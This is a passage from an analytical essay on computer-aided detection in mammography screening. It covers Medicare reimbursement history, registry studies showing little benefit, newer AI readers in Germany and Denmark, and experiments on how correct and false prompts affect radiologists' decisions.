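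Medicare set two rates. For digital mammography, which uses no film, it would pay 150% of its fee for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts. The other rate, the CAD rate, was for ordinary films that a scanner converts to digital form. It raised the payment limit for a screening mammogram from $69.23 to $84.23, though Medicare would pay less if the practice's own charge or the local fee for a diagnostic mammogram was lower. The law mentioned only the conversion of film, but Medicare's billing code also required a computer to analyse the image for potential abnormalities. Neither rate depended on evidence that the technology found more cancers.

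By 2002 CAD had its own billing code. In March 2003 Medicare raised the fee from $17.74 to $19.13, of which $15.82 paid for equipment and staff and $3.31 for the radiologist's work. (AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the old total as $17.14, but the two parts it lists add up to $17.74.) The fee for the mammogram itself was $85.65, so CAD added 22%.

Fenton estimated that a practice could recover the cost of a system in about 5,000 mammograms. "Everything after that would be money in the bank," he told the trade reporter Brendon Nafziger. At $19.13 each, 5,000 mammograms bring in about $96,000. In 2007 California Healthline's *Study* gave prices of $50,000 to $175,000, so the most expensive system would have needed about 9,100 Medicare patients to recover its cost. Practices also had running costs. Someone had to feed the films into the scanner, and in a small study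 that Masud and colleagues cite, consulting CAD added 23 seconds, or 19%, to the average reading.

The fee later shrank. Masud and colleagues report that Medicare spent $33.7 million on CAD screening fees in 2008, which is less than $8 per screen using Rao's figure of 4.3 million screens. Yet use kept rising, which suggests that the fee was not the only reason for adoption. By then many practices already owned the software, and digital mammography was removing the need to scan films.

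In the following decade, Medicare paid about $7 a mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. At those rates the country was spending over $400 million a year on CAD, and private insurers must have paid most of it. A study reported in The ASCO Post attributed $278.6 million of Medicare spending to CAD, including $163.4 million in fees. The other $115.2 million went on follow-up tests and procedures and on treating ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a non-invasive breast cancer that may never cause harm.

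### Who asked for the money

The best-documented dispute over section 104 concerned digital mammography, although a report in Diagnostic Imaging loosely called the technology CAD. In September 2000 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills that would have allowed $155 for a digital screening mammogram, more than double the rate for film. Morgan Nields, head of the manufacturer Fischer Imaging, said that his company and GE Medical Systems backed the bills, though GE declined to confirm this. The Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patients' advocacy group, also supported them. Its policy director, Diane Balma, conceded that digital mammography had so far proved only as good as film, but she saw "amazing potential" in it and pointed out that rural clinics could send digital images to distant readers.

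The American College of Radiology, whose members stood to receive some of the money, objected in a letter to the House. Nields said he was puzzled by the objection. The College's board chair, Harvey Neiman, argued that Congress should not tie payment to a technology that nobody had independently shown to be better. He wrote that passing the provision could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" were deciding what was medically appropriate. He wanted Congress to review payment for all screening mammography the following year.

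Neiman's letter was about digital mammography, so it is not evidence that radiologists opposed the $15 fee for CAD, although his argument would have applied equally well to that fee.

In a 2010 study, Fenton's team gave three reasons why Congress had paid for CAD. The manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as vital to early sales and lobbied for it. Women named breast cancer as a leading health worry, and members of Congress did not want to appear to be denying them an advance. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

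The third reason is that Congress had nobody whose job was to determine whether the device was worth buying for millions of women. The FDA had judged only that it was safe and effective enough to sell. This reason is the most useful because it explains how everyone could act sensibly and still end up paying for an unproven benefit. Other parts of the same act moved in a similar direction by telling Medicare to weigh clinical experience along with scientific evidence in its own coverage decisions. *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary written for the medical device industry, took this to mean that coverage need not rest on controlled trials alone.

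*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021) offers a more charitable explanation. Medicare paid so little for reading mammograms that skilled readers became scarce just as the government was promoting screening, and the higher payment for CAD was a response to the shortage. This may well have been part of the motive, but CAD was an odd remedy. It gives a lone radiologist more to look at, and it can save labour only where it replaces a second reader, whom American practices seldom employed. If the aim was to keep radiologists in mammography, a higher fee for every mammogram would have been more direct, and the College had wanted to discuss roughly that.

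### Did the fee cause the spread?

Fenton's study cannot prove that Medicare coverage drove the adoption of CAD. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, points out that growing awareness or better evidence could also have led radiologists to use it. Carol Lee, who chaired the College's commission on breast imaging, told Nafziger that she couldn't imagine a practice adopting a technology solely to make money. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) had already warned that a favourable coverage decision does not guarantee adoption.

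Still, there is good evidence that the fee drove adoption. Use rose more than fivefold within two years of the first payment, after three years in which FDA approval and the makers' publicity had done little to increase it. Double reading, which serves the same purpose as CAD but which American insurers did not pay for, declined while CAD spread. Jim Culley, marketing director of the manufacturer Hologic, told Nafziger that he was not surprised "that reimbursement drives behavior", though he also cited more than 40 published studies in CAD's favour.

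British screening services received no add-on fee for using CAD. Two people normally read each mammogram in Britain, so a service would buy CAD to replace one of them. Masud and colleagues cite a British analysis in which one reader with CAD cost £227 more per 1,000 women than two readers in a large screening unit, and £590 more in a small one, because equipment, training and extra assessments cost more than the reading time saved. In 2003, an American practice that bought the same kind of device could collect $19,130 for every 1,000 Medicare patients.

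In an editorial accompanying Fenton's study, Karla Kerlikowske asked doctors to demand evidence beyond FDA approval before they adopt a technology. She used pooled results that were fairly favorable to CAD. They implied that for every 100,000 women screened, CAD would find 50 additional cancers but cause 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. That is about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer. Some women and doctors would accept that trade-off, but Congress had paid for CAD before anyone could have told them what it was.

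### The end of the separate fee

Registry studies from 2007 onwards found no benefit from CAD in ordinary practice. Keen's team expected facilities to drop it in response, but found it in more than 90% of digital facilities in 2008, 2011 and 2016. The team suggested that radiologists valued the software's help with microcalcifications, and that some did not know of the registry results or did not accept them.

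In 2015, after the largest of those studies, Fenton called on Congress to withdraw the CAD benefit, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The separate fee ended on 1 January 2017, when new billing codes for mammography that included CAD replaced the old mammography and CAD codes, according to EmblemHealth (2016), a New York health insurer. According to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*, Medicare's total payment for a screening mammogram fell once the lost CAD fee was counted. But the article described the change as a simplification of the codes, one of several that year, and Medicare was bundling other procedures in the same way. The change was therefore probably not a judgement on the evidence about CAD.

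The new codes ended the extra payment for CAD, but a practice that switched its software off would still receive the same fee for the mammogram and would save only the upkeep. It is hard to say what facilities did next, because Keen's survey ends in 2016, the last year in which CAD brought in extra money.

The FDA relaxed its own requirements three years later. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved mammography CAD from class III, the strictest category, to class II. Makers of new systems no longer need full premarket approval, though they must still show that the device improves readers' performance. One commenter had asked the agency to require data from clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of users and a quality assurance process. The FDA declined all three. It said that it had not required postmarket studies in nearly 20 years of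 regulating these devices, though in 1999 it had approved R2's protocol for a post-approval study. It also said that it had seen no warning signs, and it had received no reports of problems with the devices in the previous ten years.

This is weak reassurance, because the harms CAD might cause would rarely produce a report. If a radiologist clears a mammogram that the software left unmarked and the woman turns out to have cancer, her doctors will attribute the miss to the radiologist. If a false prompt leads to a needless biopsy, the benign result comes as a relief. In both cases the device has worked as designed. Device reports are good for catching faults such as an overheating scanner, but they cannot show whether CAD changes the number of cancers found.

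### Programs that come with the machine

Computer ECG reading spread with much less argument. In *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) cited an estimate that computers processed about 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983. They thought the share had risen since. Today most recordings come with a computer reading, because manufacturers build the program into the electrocardiograph.

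A mammography practice had to choose to adopt CAD. It bought a separate machine, assigned someone to load it and billed for each use, and at any of these steps somebody could ask whether CAD worked. Hospitals buy an electrocardiograph as a recorder, but it also prints diagnostic statements at the top of the page, whether or not anyone wanted them. To refuse them, someone would have to find the setting, switch the statements off and explain why to colleagues who liked them. Insurers have no reason to demand proof that the statements are reliable, because there is no extra fee for them. CAD was also becoming a routine part of equipment purchases by 2010, when Culley said that customers ordered it with more than 90% of Hologic's diagnostic workstations.

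A program can influence doctors who did not choose it. Grauer's team collected ECGs from 115 consecutive patients at a family practice service in Gainesville, Florida. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts read them first without the computer's interpretations and then with them. The primary care physicians changed something in 45% of their readings and the experts in 39%. Of the primary care physicians' changes, 90% brought their readings closer to the computer's. Half brought them closer to the experts' readings, and 17% took them further from the experts'.

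On balance the program appears to have been useful, though the standard it was judged against was poor, since the two experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings. The program also had a serious weakness, because it gave no strong sign of a heart attack in 3 of the 8 patients with a probable or definite acute one. The four doctors had already read those tracings for themselves, and none overlooked a heart attack, but in an ordinary clinic doctors have the program's reading from the start.

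### Paying for AI

The 2017 billing change also means that a practice that buys one of the newer AI programs for reading mammograms gets no higher fee for it. Mun and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that insurers would ever again pay extra for AI in radiology. Sellers have to persuade practices that the software will save enough time or improve diagnoses enough to cover its price.

Alternatively, the practice can charge the patient. By 2024 RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centres, was offering women an AI reading of their mammograms for about $40 out of pocket, roughly twice what Medicare had paid for CAD in 2003. This spares insurers from paying for an unproven service, but it leaves each woman to decide whether the service is worth paying for, a question Congress failed to ask about CAD in 2000. She has less information than Congress had and more reason to be afraid of declining.

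### Use without belief

These adoption figures do not measure trust. Rao and colleagues concluded that radiologists had "embraced" CAD "in an effort to improve cancer detection", but their data were billing codes, which do not record motives. A code for CAD shows that a practice owned the software and charged for running it. The claim would look the same whether the radiologist studied every prompt, glanced at them or ignored them. The radiologist reading the films was often not the person who had decided to buy the system.

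Ridley's *Many radiologists favor double reading over mammo CAD* describes a survey by Tracy Onega of Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center and colleagues that asked radiologists about their beliefs. They surveyed 257 community radiologists by post in 2006 and 2007, with a response rate of 71%.

| | CAD | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Used it for more than half of screens | 64% | under 5% |
| Thought it improved cancer detection | 55% | 74% |
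| Thought it lowered recall rates | 65% | 50% |

More radiologists believed in a second reading by a colleague than in one by the computer, yet at least twelve times as many relied mainly on the computer as on a colleague. The lack of a fee for double reading easily explains this, as does the time it took from another radiologist. It is harder to explain why most of these radiologists thought CAD reduced recalls (third row), when even the makers' own reader tests had found small increases. Onega concluded that radiologists' perceptions may influence how they use CAD and double reading more than whether they use them. Lee, for example, told Nafziger that CAD was "sort of like a spell-check" and that there was no question it picked up additional cancers, but she did not use it in her own practice.

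Some of what CAD provided may have been reassurance. In a small timing study cited by Masud and colleagues, five radiologists read 267 cases. Seeing the CAD marks changed their confidence in 59 cases, more often upwards than downwards, but changed their conclusion in only 5. A radiologist might reasonably pay for that reassurance, but whether it is warranted depends on how much less likely cancer is when CAD leaves a film unmarked.

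We can still learn something about trust from adoption records if we follow them over time. Jacovi and colleagues proposed a test of trust in which researchers secretly make a tool worse. Something roughly similar happened to CAD without being planned. The evidence about the software got worse, though the software itself did not, and the share of facilities using it hardly changed over eight years. Some radiologists at those facilities may have quietly stopped looking at the prompts, but whatever kept CAD in place was not responding to the evidence.

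The newer AI programs have spread without a separate fee. Joud Almogati and colleagues surveyed 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, and AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer. Users saw less benefit than they had expected, and the researchers called for further refinement and validation. This is a healthier pattern than the one Onega found, because users are at least checking whether the product does what was promised.

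A radiologist's own experience is a poor guide to whether the AI helps. At the rates in the worked example, someone who reads 3,000 screening mammograms a year will miss two or three cancers. If the AI catches half of those, she will find about one more cancer a year, and she may never learn that she would have missed it.

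## What cancer registries showed about mammography CAD in practice

Researchers can see what a single radiologist cannot by pooling many radiologists' records and tracing which of the women they cleared turned out to have cancer. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries funded by the National Cancer Institute, lets them do this. By 2015 its database covered 14.3 million mammograms and 154,000 breast cancers, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

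### How the consortium counts missed cancers

Each registry collects the radiologist's assessment of every screening mammogram, along with the woman's age, her breast density and the time since her last mammogram. American radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale from 0 to 5. Researchers count a grade of 0 (more images needed), 4 or 5 (both suspicious) as a recall, and a 1 (normal) or 2 (benign) as a clearance. A 3 (probably benign) counts as a recall only if the radiologist also asked for an immediate work-up.

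The consortium then links these records to a tumour registry, which collects cancer diagnoses for a whole state or region. Researchers count a missed cancer if a woman is diagnosed within twelve months of a clear mammogram. This includes diagnoses made at other hospitals, which the clinic that cleared her might never have heard about.

Some of these "missed" cancers were invisible on the film or developed after it was taken, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%. Researchers also count a recall as a success whenever the woman has cancer, even if the radiologist recalled her because of a different spot. This slightly favours any tool that increases recalls, but neither flaw matters much in a comparison of readings with and without CAD.

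### More recalls, about as many cancers

An early study, reported by David Gur and colleagues in 2004, covered 24 radiologists in one academic practice who had read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. Without CAD, they recalled 11.39% of patients and found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms; with it, the figures were 11.40% and 3.55. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from an 11% loss to a 19% gain, so a useful benefit was still possible, though the 20% gain that CAD's most optimistic supporters expected fell just outside the interval. Gur's team used the practice's own databases rather than tumour registries and reported only recalls and detected cancers, so they could not say whether radiologists missed fewer cancers with CAD.

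Joshua Fenton's team could. In April 2007 they published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, all of them choosing R2's ImageChecker, and used it for an average of 18 months. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the number of biopsies rose by 19.7%, as Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, reported on the day of publication. Per 1,000 mammograms, the change looked like this:

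| | Before CAD | With CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 | +31 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 | +2.9 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 | +0.05 |
| of these, invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 | −0.35 |
| of these, DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 | +0.40 |

Fenton's team estimated 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each extra cancer detected with CAD. They probably started from sensitivity, which rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. About 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, so a rise of 3.6 points means 0.18 extra cancers detected per 1,000, or one for roughly 170 extra recalls. Dividing the extra recalls by the rise in the detection rate gives 620 per extra cancer, but that rise, 0.05 per 1,000, is too small and uncertain for the result to be reliable.

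That rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77.3% to 89.4%. R2 had promised the FDA a rise from about 80 cancers found in 100 to almost 88. Fenton's data could not rule out a gain that large, or a small loss. The team estimated that settling the question would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. But the increase in recalls, nearly 1,000 of them, was far too large to be due to chance.

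Fenton's team also asked whether CAD had merely made radiologists more suspicious. A radiologist who lowers her threshold for recall finds more cancers and recalls more healthy women, but her AUC stays the same because she has only moved along her ROC curve. The team estimated an AUC of 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, after adjusting for differences in patients, radiologists and facilities. If that is right, radiologists would have done better to recall a few more of the women they already had doubts about than to use CAD.

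### The dispute of 2007

In an editorial accompanying the paper, Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center called it "the most comprehensive analysis" of CAD in breast screening so far, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. He did not expect the paper to end the use of CAD. Most of the people Ridley interviewed defended CAD, and several had specific objections.

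Stamatia Destounis of the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, thought the radiologists had still been learning to use the marks. Fenton answered that an 18-month learning curve would itself be a problem. His team had also excluded each facility's first three months with CAD from the analysis, and the loss of specificity became slightly larger. They found no sign that the loss faded over time. These results rule out a short learning period as the explanation, but they don't show what happens after several years, since no facility in the study had used CAD for much more than two.

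The argument over DCIS was harder to settle. DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found at the seven facilities after they installed CAD. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, took this as a sign that CAD was catching cancers earlier, because he believed that most DCIS detected by mammography later becomes invasive. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, objected to calling the detection of early cancers a "harm". Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that the woman would never have known about them, and that mammography without CAD might catch others in time.

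The percentages are based on small numbers of cancers. At the earlier rates, radiologists would have found about 37 cases of DCIS and 93 invasive cancers in the mammograms they read with CAD. They found 49 cases of DCIS and 82 invasive cancers. The DCIS share rose mainly because radiologists found more DCIS, but finding fewer invasive cancers accounted for roughly a third of the rise. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. If finding DCIS early prevents invasive cancer, the benefit would appear years later, too late for this study to measure.

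Smith and Destounis also pointed out that patients at the facilities without CAD were older, had denser breasts and came for mammograms less regularly, and that the radiologists there were more experienced. But Fenton's team had compared the seven facilities with their own earlier results, and the patients and staff there hardly changed. The differences in patients also weaken the criticism, because taken together they should have led the facilities without CAD to recall more women. Those facilities did recall more women (11.2%) than the seven did before installing CAD, but fewer than the seven did afterwards. Smith also said that "virtually none" of the conclusions were statistically significant, which was true for cancers but wrong for recalls and biopsies.

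Fenton's team conceded that R2 had updated its software since 2002, but replied that they knew of no study in community practice in which a newer version had found more cancers. That was a fair answer in 2007, but critics can object that the software studied is out of date whenever a new version appears, and a registry needs years to collect enough cancers. Hall expected new technology to make larger studies of CAD "quickly passé" too.

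Carl D'Orsi was a co-author of Fenton's paper, but he had also worked on the archive study that estimated CAD could cut missed cancers by 77%, and he owned shares in R2 and was a paid adviser to it. He blamed the fall in accuracy on the false marks and concluded that radiologists must use CAD as its maker intended and trust their own reading. He may well have been right, but a hospital's results with CAD also depend on its radiologists' habits, and the registry measured the combined effect.

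Tommy Cupples, a radiologist in South Carolina, said that nobody could judge CAD without knowing the size and stage of the cancers it helped to find. Fenton agreed that this needed further work, and the criticism led directly to the next study.

### Larger registry studies

In 2011 his team reported on more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months, and 1,013 women screened with it had cancer, according to NEJM Clinician. That was more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

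Cancers found after CAD was introduced were no smaller or less advanced than those found before. According to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011), invasive tumours averaged 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes was 73% before CAD and 74% after.

The recall rate rose much less than in 2007, from 8.4% to 8.9%, or 5 extra recalls per 1,000 women instead of 31. (Yee's article reports a rise in the false-positive rate from 8% to 9%, but that is a rounding effect, since the specificities of 91.9% and 91.4% in NEJM Clinician correspond to 8.1% and 8.6%.) Fenton's first seven facilities may have been unrepresentative by chance, radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, or newer software may have placed fewer of them. Either of the last two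 explanations would mean that the critics of 2007 were partly right about the harm, though not about the benefit.

Fenton did not test whether CAD software could find tumours, although Neff (2011), in *CAD Ineffective, Counterproductive For Breast Cancer Patients*, wrote that the technology "fails to spot breast tumors". The software may have marked most of the tumours, as it did in the archive studies, while the radiologists either saw them anyway or ignored the marks. Yee reported that Fenton suspected doctors in daily practice used CAD less carefully than doctors in a study.

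Both of his studies used scanned film. In 2015 Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues reported on 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Women with cancer | 2,520 | 639 |
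| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, which answers the objection that radiologists were still learning to use it better than leaving out three months had in Fenton's study. The earlier increase in recalls had also disappeared.

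Lehman's study was also large enough to test the early promise that CAD would help find more cancers. An odds ratio compares the odds of catching a cancer (cancers caught divided by cancers missed) with and without CAD, and 1 means no difference. A rise in sensitivity from 80% to 88% would give an odds ratio of about 1.8. Lehman's adjusted odds ratio was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. Even at the top of that range, sensitivity would rise by only about one percentage point, or one more cancer found for every 20,000 women.

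The 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.53). According to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, Lehman suggested that some radiologists had become "overly dependent on the technology" and ignored lesions that CAD left unmarked. This explanation is plausible, since readers do miss more unmarked cancers in some experiments.

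But her team rightly warned readers to treat this subgroup result with caution. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the cancer rate in the rest of the study, those would include around 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about two dozen. A few more misses would have made the effect much weaker. The confidence interval, from 0.29 to 0.97, only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

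### What confounding could and could not explain

None of these studies assigned women to CAD at random, so another factor associated with CAD use could have caused or hidden a difference. This is called confounding, and the studies contain clear examples.

In Lehman's data, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women whose previous mammogram was about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. A cancer that has grown for two years is easier to see than one that has grown for one. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women whose last mammogram was 9 to 15 months earlier, and 88% when the gap was 21 to 27 months. The radiologists without CAD therefore had somewhat easier cancers to find. If both groups of women had the same mix of gaps as the group screened without CAD, the two-point difference in sensitivity would shrink by about a third.

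In Fenton's 2011 study, the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms fell from 3.6 to 3.2 at the facilities that adopted CAD. This drop doesn't show that CAD made radiologists miss cancers, because fewer of the women may have had cancer in the later years. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reported that the odds ratio for finding a cancer was 1.01 after Fenton's team adjusted for the women's characteristics, their use of hormone therapy and the year.

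Confounding is a much poorer explanation for the jump in recalls in 2007, because the jump happened at the same facilities with much the same women. Those facilities started with fewer recalls than the others, so some rise towards the average would have been natural, but their recall rates rose well above it.

Confounding cannot easily explain the missing benefit either. A hidden difference between the groups could conceal a gain of a point or two, but in Lehman's study it would have had to conceal about eight points, even after adjustment for the women's age, their race, the time since their last mammogram and the year. Confounding would also have had to hide the gain in Fenton's second study, which compared facilities before and after they adopted CAD.

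Supporters of CAD could point to studies that avoided this problem. In *Screening mammograms*, Morton, Whaley and colleagues had radiologists interpret 21,349 mammograms first without CAD and then with it, so each woman served as her own comparison and the groups could not differ. The design's weakness is that the radiologist knows during the first reading that the software will follow. If she looks less carefully as a result, she may miss cancers she would otherwise have found. The study then credits CAD with the ones a prompt recovers and does not count the rest as losses. And if radiologists follow the maker's instructions, the second reading can only add cancers to the first. A registry comparison includes any such loss of attention, which is a good reason to give it more weight on whether CAD helps in ordinary practice.

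### AI readers in routine screening

The newer AI readers learn from large collections of labelled mammograms, and most studies have tested them on stored films. Eleven of the 13 studies in a 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, were simulations on past cases. The PRAIM study instead followed 461,818 women through routine screening at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

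Two radiologists read each mammogram in the German programme, and a conference decides on any that either finds suspicious. The software came from Vara, a company that employed some of PRAIM's authors. It tags nearly 60% of mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has a "safety net" alert that, unlike a CAD prompt, appears only if the radiologist clears the mammogram. The alert shows the suspicious area with a request for a second look.

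Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read quickly through the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore included more than its share of healthy women, which could have invalidated the comparison. The researchers learned of this from user feedback and had to change their analysis plan.

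They estimated, for each mammogram, the probability *e* that this particular group of readers would use the AI viewer for a film with this tag. A mammogram read with AI then got the weight 1 − *e*, and one read without it got the weight *e*. Readers who almost always or almost never used the AI counted for little, and most of the weight went to films that could have ended up in either group. The adjustment made a large difference:

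| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the gain in cancers found comes from the adjustment. That is reasonable, because a surplus of healthy women in the AI group would have hidden part of any real gain. The recall result is harder to accept. Extra healthy women should have lowered the recall rate in the AI group, yet the unadjusted rate there was higher. The reversal after adjustment must therefore come mainly from accounting for who read the films, presumably because radiologists who recall many women also used the AI more. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment. None of these methods would correct for a radiologist switching viewers because a film looked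 difficult to her in a way that the AI's tag did not reflect.

The safety net results depend less on the weighting. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, close to the adjusted gain. The second radiologist may have caught some of these cancers anyway, so 204 is best taken as an upper limit on how many the alerts added. Still, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas CAD placed thousands of false marks for each cancer it added, so radiologists have much less reason to learn to ignore the safety net's alerts.

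The AI results resemble those for CAD in the type of cancer found. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS and 0.4 was invasive, and the invasive increase was not statistically significant. Feig and Fenton's disagreement over CAD could apply to these figures too. Radiologists with AI also found more invasive cancers of the slowest-growing grade and fewer of the fastest-growing. The decrease in fast-growing cancers may be due to chance or a remaining difference between the groups, since there is no obvious reason why AI would make a radiologist overlook aggressive tumours.

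Denmark's results are more favourable. When its screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 23.9 to 16.3 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review. The share of detected tumours measuring 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. This is a comparison over time, like Fenton's, but here cancers and false alarms moved in opposite directions. They would have moved together if radiologists had become more or less suspicious, or if there had been a change in the share of women attending for the first time, who have both more cancers and more recalls. Better mammography machines or more skilled readers could still have contributed.

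PRAIM does not yet have the count of missed cancers that made the American registries so useful. Eisemann and colleagues waited at least 200 days after each screen, long enough to confirm the cancers that radiologists had found, but they expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether interval cancers fall. A Swedish randomised trial of AI has also examined that question. If interval cancers do not fall, many of the extra cancers detected may be ones that could have waited or would never have caused harm.

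The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI on 115,973 stored British mammograms and counted cancers over the next 39 months. The radiologists who read each film first had a sensitivity of 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for the AI. Lehman's radiologists had about twice the sensitivity of the British ones, but she followed women for at most a year. A 39-month count includes cancers that nobody could have seen on the original film. The AI's advantage over the radiologists who read the same films is meaningful, but its 54.1% doesn't show how it would compare with an American radiologist.

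Google's researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold for recall needed recalibrating.

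## How wrong advice changes expert decisions in experiments

Unlike registry data, an experiment can show what a radiologist does when a particular prompt is right, wrong or missing, provided the researchers know where every cancer is and which ones the software marked. Paul Taylor of University College London and colleagues published the most useful experiment of this kind on CAD in 2004. Another British team then analysed the data decision by decision, and *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) summarises the results.

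### Fifty readers and no average effect

Taylor's team wanted to know whether less qualified staff could replace a radiologist as second reader with help from CAD. They recruited 30 radiologists, 5 breast clinicians and 15 radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) who had also trained to read them. Each of the 50 readers judged the same 180 cases, 60 of them women with cancer, twice, at least a week apart, once with prompts from R2's ImageChecker and once without. On average, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

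CAD could have reduced the readers' errors much more than it did. Without CAD, the readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong, or 24.7%. ImageChecker had marked the right place in 314 of those 741. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and still found all the cancers they found without help, their errors would have dropped to 427, or 14.3%. With CAD, they made 724 errors, or 24.2%.

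| Wrong decisions about cancers | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer | 314 | 279 |
| CAD did not mark the cancer | 427 | 445 |
| All | 741 | 724 |

Warren Burhenne's team had relied on the same two assumptions when they estimated that CAD could cut missed cancers by 77%. Under those assumptions, missed cancers in Taylor's trial should have fallen by 42%, but they fell by about 2%.

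Readers using CAD failed to recall a woman with cancer 279 times even though a prompt marked the right place. In 144 of these decisions, most readers had recalled the same woman without CAD, so her cancer was not especially hard to see. Readers evidently dismissed some correct prompts along with the false ones.

The potential gain was also smaller than CAD's accuracy would suggest. ImageChecker correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers. If its failures had been unrelated to the readers', about three-quarters of the readers' 741 errors, or 556, would have been on cancers it had marked. Only 314 were, because the software and the readers tended to fail on the same cancers. Without CAD, readers missed 14% of the cancers the software could mark and 57% of those it could not. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that developers should tune CAD to the kinds of cancer that readers miss. Such a program could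 help more than one that marks more cancers overall.

Many individual decisions also changed in ways the average does not show. When the team compared each reader's two decisions about the same cancer, 220 were better with CAD and 202 were worse. Much of this is ordinary inconsistency, since people often change their minds about a difficult film. But inconsistency alone would produce the same balance of better and worse decisions whether or not CAD had marked the cancer. On correctly marked cancers, 147 decisions improved and 113 got worse, while on the others 73 improved and 89 got worse. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

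So readers were not simply ignoring CAD, although that would also have produced an average effect near zero. If *m* is the share of cancers that CAD marks correctly,

average change in sensitivity = *m* × (gain on marked cancers) − (1 − *m*) × (loss on the others).

In the trial, readers gained about 1.6 percentage points on cancers that CAD marked and lost 2.3 on those it did not. CAD marked 75% of the cancers (*m* = 0.75), so the average change was a gain of about 0.6 points. If it had marked only half, the same readers would have lost about 0.4 points on average. The 1.6-point gain and the 2.3-point loss are both small enough to be due to chance, so the 0.4-point figure is only an illustration. It shows why a finding of "no effect" may not hold at a hospital with different patients.

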